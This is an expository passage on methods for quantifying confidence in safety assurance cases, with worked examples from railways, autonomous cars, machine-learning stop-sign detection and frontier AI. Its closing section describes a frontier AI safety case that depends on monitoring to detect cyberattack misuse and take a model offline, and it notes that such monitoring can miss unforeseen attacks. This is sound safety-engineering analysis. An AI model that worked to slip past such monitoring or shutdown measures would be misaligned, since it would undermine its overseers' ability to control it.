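The most thorough criticism of such methods came from the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve techniques, including Hobbs and Lloyd's. They repeated the published examples where they could, then altered them slightly to see whether the answers remained believable.

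Graydon and Holloway found that nine of the techniques could give implausible answers. One method, by Ayoub and colleagues, rates how sufficient the evidence is for each claim. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument about 21 hazards and made the evidence on one of them almost worthless. The rating of the main safety claim fell only from 80% to 77%. They then counted 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the rating dropped to 8%. With another method, they cut confidence in the completeness of a hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell from 90% to 86%.

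Hobbs and Lloyd's technique was one of the three for which Graydon and Holloway found no counterexample. They reproduced the 81% for the safety manual, but gave up on finding a counterexample because they could not tell what the claims meant. The table allowed a 20% chance that customers had the information they needed even if the manual defined no safe state. This could mean that customers could manage without that definition, or that they might find it somewhere else. An engineer has to answer such questions before choosing a link strength, and another engineer might answer them differently. Graydon and Holloway also found no evidence that the technique worked, apart from Hobbs and Lloyd's own experience.

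Under the same kind of test, the newer paper's Noisy-AND formula handles worthless evidence well. If a claim needs all 21 hazards dealt with, every link strength is 100% and confidence in one hazard is 5%, confidence in the claim cannot exceed 5%. But the result also depends on how finely the engineer divides the hazards. Three hazards at 95% each give a combined confidence of 86%, while 21 at 95% give 34%. An engineer who splits a hazard into seven parts ought to be more confident about each part than she was about the whole, but she has to make that adjustment herself.

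A worse problem with the Noisy-OR is that no piece of evidence can lower the result. Suppose the team has 90% confidence in a proof, and then runs a test that the algorithm fails. The failed test gives the claim no support, so x or v is zero and the total stays at 90%. A sensible engineer would stop and find out why the test failed. Under eliminative argumentation she would record the failure as a defeater, but the formula has no term for one.

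### Logic first, numbers last

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's in London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI in California, think that most of these absurd results come from calculating too early. They have developed a stricter kind of assurance case called Assurance 2.0, which they explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). Each claim must follow logically from the claims beneath it. If the lower claims merely suggest it, something is missing and the developers have to find out what. Reviewers also raise defeaters, and the developers must answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible.

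An argument gets numbers only after it has passed all these checks. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use this order to answer the NASA study. Reviewers would never have accepted that the developers had dealt with a hazard when the evidence was almost worthless, so the argument would have failed before anybody calculated an average. The failed test would also have stopped the work.

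They also choose a formula according to how the lower claims are related. Take three claims with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%. If the main claim needs all three and they are independent, confidence in it is 61%. If they are independent ways of removing the same doubts, it is 99.7%. If the main claim needs all three but the engineer assumes nothing about how they depend on one another, she can only say that confidence in it is at least 55%. A Noisy-AND and a Noisy-OR with full link strength and no leakage give the first two results, respectively. An engineer using Hobbs's method can therefore introduce a larger error by choosing the wrong one of the two than by misjudging any single input by ten points.

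Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidence levels routinely, but stopped doing so as a general rule because the result at the top of a large argument was always very low. They still multiply where each step depends on the one before. For more complicated dependencies, they recommend a Bayesian network, which somebody has to design for each argument because the argument's diagram does not contain the necessary information.

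In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, a team tests software against a specification and needs a reliable way of telling a pass from a failure. Using probabilities they admit are invented, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that incorrect software passes 33% of the time, or 13% if the team first makes sure that the specification is easy to test against. They say that the relationships matter more than the values, which is very close to Hobbs's own defence. But they set Hobbs and Lloyd's method aside because it used a network in place of an explicit argument. That complaint does not apply to the railway example, which starts from a GSN diagram.

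Their answer to the NASA study is convincing for extreme cases. Reviewers will not accept a claim in which they have 5% confidence. But they also have to accept or reject claims in the middle, and the calculation above treated a claim at 80% as true. Much of the difficulty has moved from choosing a number to deciding what to accept, where people can disagree just as much and the disagreement leaves less of a record.

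Graydon and Holloway had asked for evidence that different people applying a technique to the same argument would get similar results. Neither Hobbs and colleagues nor Bloomfield and Rushby report a trial of this kind. Hobbs's method could pass one more easily, since he doesn't need the percentages to agree. Two teams could separately annotate the same safety case and list the five people or instruments whose failure would do the most harm. If the lists had little in common, the method would fail the test even though it only compares ratios.

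## An autonomous car and a child on a skateboard: safety cases for learned components

The computer in the railway example follows rules that engineers wrote. An autonomous car cannot rely on written rules alone, because nobody knows how to write one that reliably picks out a child in a camera image. Its makers instead train a neural network on many labelled pictures. Engineers call such a part a learned component, because its behavior comes from training data. Hobbs made up an accident to show how such a car could hit somebody even though every part worked.

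### Nothing failed

On Embedded, Hobbs asked White to imagine an autonomous car with an ordinary car close behind it. A child on a skateboard comes down a hill towards the road. The camera system identifies the object as a child with a probability of 80% (Hobbs says 87% a moment later). It could also be a dog or a paper bag blowing about. Another part of the car correctly measures the object's speed as 15 km/h.

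The decision system then applies a rule that children do not travel at 15 km/h unless they are on bicycles. There is no bicycle, so it rules out a child and classifies the object as a paper bag. Braking hard for a paper bag might injure the people in the car behind, so the car does not brake.

Hobbs told a simpler version years earlier in his Carleton lecture. According to OBJ, an Ottawa business publication, the car in that version was 82% certain that a small object was a child, could not swerve without risking a collision, and might have had to decide at random. The skateboard version is more useful to engineers because it contains a mistake they could find and correct.

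The study of such dangers is called safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Engineers traditionally ask what would happen if a part broke, but in a SOTIF analysis they ask what could go wrong even if every part did what its designers intended. The international SOTIF standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, came out the month before Hobbs spoke to White. Hobbs also cited a study which found that nothing had failed in 93% of dangerous situations. He did not name the study, and because it mainly covered medicine, the figure may not apply to cars.

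Hobbs took another example, apparently a real one, from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. An American military aircraft was carrying a missile from one base to another, along with a dummy that the pilot was to fire at a second American aircraft for practice. The pilot tried to fire the dummy, but an antenna was in its way. The designers had programmed the control software to choose whichever missile had the better shot, so the software fired the real missile, which destroyed the other aircraft. The pilot of that aircraft got out.

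White suggested that the car should avoid hitting anything it was unsure about. Hobbs replied with the case of the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. By his account, the developers first programmed the car to stop for anything it did not recognize. It stopped every ten minutes, so they gave it a list of things to stop for. A woman riding a bicycle would have been on the list, but a woman pushing one was not. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes the same crash a little differently. In that account, the car detected an object several seconds beforehand, but did not classify it as a pedestrian and failed to track the woman, Elaine Herzberg, as she moved.

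### What a probability would have changed

The decision system threw away the camera's 87%. It could have combined that figure with the speed instead. Hobbs does not do this calculation, and the figures for speed here are invented. Suppose that the object is either a child (87%) or a paper bag (13%), and that 2% of children near a road move at about 15 km/h, compared with 30% of blowing bags. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the object is a child, given its speed:

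P = (0.87 × 0.02) / (0.87 × 0.02 + 0.13 × 0.30) ≈ 0.31

The bag is now the more likely explanation, but a 31% chance of a child is a strong reason to brake. If braking would save the child, the car should brake as long as hitting a child is more than about 2.2 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. The rule in Hobbs's story in effect replaces the 2% with zero, which makes the probability of a child zero even if the camera had been 99.9% sure.

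The engineer's estimate of how many children move that fast does not need to be accurate. If she thought only one child in a thousand did, the probability that the object was a child would still be about 2%. But a car that braked at 2% would make about 45 needless stops for every child, which is the same problem Uber had. The calculation also requires the camera's percentages to be calibrated, so that about 87 of every 100 objects it scores at 87% really are children.

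Most importantly, someone still has to think of skateboards, or at least admit that children may move quickly for reasons they haven't thought of. Hobbs's wife tells him that engineers aren't imaginative enough to do this and need help from people who don't write software. White could easily imagine a fast-moving child because she lives on a hill and has seen children roller-blade down it.

Hobbs offers one technique, which is to structure brainstorming with keywords such as "none", "less", "too early" and "too late". It comes from a standard that an assessor pointed him to. He expected it to be useless and found it fairly useful. An engineer who applied the keyword "more" to the speed of a child might well have thought of the skateboard.

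UL 4600 also gives examples of awkward situations. In one, somebody leaving a burning building calls their car, which has to reach them on the wrong side of the road among fire hoses and a crowd. But no list can be complete. Hobbs points out that hardly any car will ever meet an aircraft landing on the road, though sooner or later one will. Suppose each car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of meeting any particular kind of surprise. No single kind seems worth preparing for, but if there are 10,000 kinds, a fleet of a million cars will meet about 10,000 surprises a year.

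### Advertising boards and aspirin

An engineer can read the written rule that causes the skateboard accident, but she cannot read a neural network in the same way. Hobbs says he knows the people at a car company in southern Germany whose autonomous cars learned to drive around a test track perfectly. The company then built an identical track elsewhere, and the cars could not get around it. They had learned to steer by the advertising boards, turning right at the one for Coca-Cola, for instance, and the second track had different advertisements. Hobbs doesn't name the company, so outsiders cannot check the story. If the story is accurate, more testing on the first track would have made the engineers more confident without revealing the problem.

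Hobbs borrows the term "intellectual debt" from Jonathan Zittrain for using something that works before anybody knows how it works. People took aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain, so nobody could predict how it would interact with a new drug. Hobbs fears the same problem when engineers connect two learned components. Even if each does well in its own tests, nobody can predict what they will do together.

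Such surprises also occur in systems without learned components. Around 2010, researchers sailed a ship into an area off the east coast of Britain where they were jamming GPS signals. They expected the navigation system to go wrong, but the radar failed as well. The manufacturer insisted that the radar did not use GPS, but one of its suppliers had built a component that took the time from GPS. Hobbs calls this an accidental system. Somebody could trace the radar fault by asking the suppliers, but no supplier can say what a network has learned from its pictures.

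A listener asked Hobbs how to ensure that a system with machine learning was acceptably safe if nobody could fully inspect it. He said the question was "to some extent, impossible to answer". He was no more hopeful about testing, the usual remedy, which he calls "digital homeopathy" because it covers so little of a modern program.

### What Hobbs proposes

Hobbs does not conclude that people should give up on autonomy. *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* (Twomey, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) analyzes accident reports from air traffic control, aviation, roads and shipping, and suggests where autonomous functions could have changed the outcome. Such reports are one-sided because they leave out most of the accidents that people prevented. Even so, human operators are the right comparison for the maker of an autonomous system to use.

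For the car, as for an operating system, Hobbs proposes a goal-based safety case that records every doubt. The stakeholders agree on its structure before anybody collects evidence. The advertising boards show why the doubts matter. The cars completed the track, so they would have passed a checklist that asked for successful test drives. The undercutting doubt is whether driving that track shows that a car can follow a road.

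He also wants engineers to revise their confidence after the product is in use. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that has driven for many hours in the United States and Europe, leading its makers to conclude that it responds correctly to traffic lights. Then it encounters one of Québec's horizontal traffic lights, which have square lamps, or follows a truck carrying traffic lights as cargo. Hobbs and colleagues say the structure of the argument can stay the same, but confidence in the evidence falls because the evidence turns out to be incomplete.

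In their own formulas, the link strength should fall, because the record of those hours is still sound but proves less than the engineers thought. Leaving the structure alone also seems optimistic, since a maker that wants to sell cars in Québec probably needs a new claim about Québec's lights, with its own evidence. Before anyone can revise the safety case, someone has to find out that a car misread a light, and the car itself may not detect the mistake.

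A developer who follows this approach will write down better questions about a neural network, but it is not a worked method. It does not specify how many pictures the network needs, how to find out what the network has learned, or how much confidence to place in it.

Standards bodies have begun to fill the gap. The third edition of Hobbs's textbook is for engineers who have to satisfy standards such as ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned object detector, building an assurance argument in the process.

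### York's stop sign

The University of York has a more detailed process, called AMLAS. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain it using the example of a network that has to detect stop signs. AMLAS has six stages, and developers fill in a ready-made GSN pattern for each one, so they build the safety case as they develop the network.

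They first work out what the rest of the car needs from the network. In the example, the network must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. In the second stage, they turn these needs into a target they can measure on a network, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed signs.

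The translation can hide dangerous failures. Suppose that a detector never notices one stop sign in 20, perhaps because those signs have faded, and finds all the others in every frame. It could be right in 95% of all frames, and the car would still drive through one stop sign in 20. The developers have to check each sign separately, because a single average score doesn't show whether the same signs are missed every time. Paterson and colleagues require a justification that the score meets the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise measures among their open questions.

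The third stage is about data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. If the pictures come from Germany and the car is for Britain, the developers have to remove pictures of signs that British roads don't have. They must also cover every realistic combination of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. With three or four levels of each, there are up to 1,728 combinations for one kind of sign.

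The team trains the network in the fourth stage. In the fifth, it verifies the network on separate pictures that the people who trained it have not seen. These pictures should be difficult, showing, for example, a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. A second track with different advertisements would have been this kind of test. In the last stage, the developers install the network in the car and test it again, because a version compressed to fit the car's computer may perform worse. They also arrange to monitor it.

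AMLAS would have helped with the advertising boards but not with the skateboard. The network in Hobbs's story identified the child, so its safety case could have been excellent. The mistake was in the rule that overrode the network. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must combine AMLAS with guidance on the whole system, such as ISO 21448 or York's SACE (University of York, 2022; revised July 2026).

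The stop sign is an invented example, and the team is still evaluating the process. Other researchers have applied it to emergency braking for pedestrians, and it has also been used for wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment. The most informative case may be a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the system was in use, people noticed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a danger the original analysis had missed. They had to go back to the hazard analysis as well as lower their confidence in the evidence.

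### When confidence changes

Engineers can revise their confidence in a system in service by counting its successes. By about 2020, researchers were applying Bayesian statistics to the reliability of neural networks in this way, starting from a cautious estimate and revising it as evidence from use came in. In the simplest version, an engineer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a car handle 10,000 traffic lights correctly should put the chance of failure at the next one at 1 in 10,002. This assumes that the next light is like the others, which is false if the car drives into Québec, where traffic lights are different.

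Diemert, who has written about safety cases with Hobbs, wants engineers to update a safety case as new information arrives. His thesis concerns dynamic assurance cases, in which engineers reassess their confidence whenever the argument, the evidence or a measurement from the running system changes. He doubts that percentages suit this purpose. Nobody can say whether a rise in confidence from 0.87 to 0.89 means anything, and someone still has to choose the confidence level below which to withdraw the product. People also mistake a degree of belief for a failure rate, as Diemert did when he first encountered these methods.

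He also finds Hobbs and Lloyd's choice between a Noisy-AND and a Noisy-OR too restrictive. An engineer may think that once she is confident enough in one claim, only another claim matters, and neither formula easily expresses that.

Diemert's alternative, Certus, is a small language in which engineers rate claims in words such as "very high" and write their own rules for combining the ratings. A rule can lower a rating automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. This would suit the Québec example well, as long as somebody had chosen a measurement that the misread light would affect. Certus also lets defeaters count against a claim, which Hobbs's formulas do not. However, engineers still need to choose a threshold, and two engineers may mean different things by "high".

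### Safety cases for frontier AI

AMLAS is meant for networks with a narrow task, not for large language models. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, have taken up safety cases separately. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that these companies have borrowed the name without most of the method. Too often, a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behavior and argues that it is therefore safe to release. Hobbs has the same complaint about safety cases that are written only at the end of a project.

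Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. They want AI developers to list hazards, remove or reduce each one, and record who accepts the remaining risk, starting before training and continuing until the model is retired. For example, a developer cannot remove everything about chemical weapons from the vast amount of text a model learns from. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and have a named person accept the remaining risk.

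This would be an improvement, but the comparison with engines is imperfect. An engineer can usually explain how a design decision affects an engine, while the developer of a language model often cannot say how a change in training produced a change in behavior. This is another example of Zittrain's intellectual debt. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to be difficult to apply here.

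In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in a safety case using Bloomfield and Rushby's method. They took a small part of an argument that a model would not make cyberattacks unacceptably more dangerous. The part they took was the claim that if somebody used the model for a new kind of attack, the developer would notice and take the model offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model.

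This fragment had seven components, all necessary. To have 95% confidence in the whole, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard, and a complete safety case has many more components.

They still recommend the exercise, because looking for the numbers makes people examine the argument more closely. They also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to supply the estimates, so that others could repeat the process. That makes an estimate easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate.

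The hardest part to estimate was the first day. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot foresee every kind of attack. But to estimate the remaining risk, it must judge how likely the monitoring is to miss an attack nobody has imagined, and how much harm that attack would do. Barrett and colleagues had no method for this. They suggested that developers put more effort into resilience, so that unforeseen attacks would do less damage.
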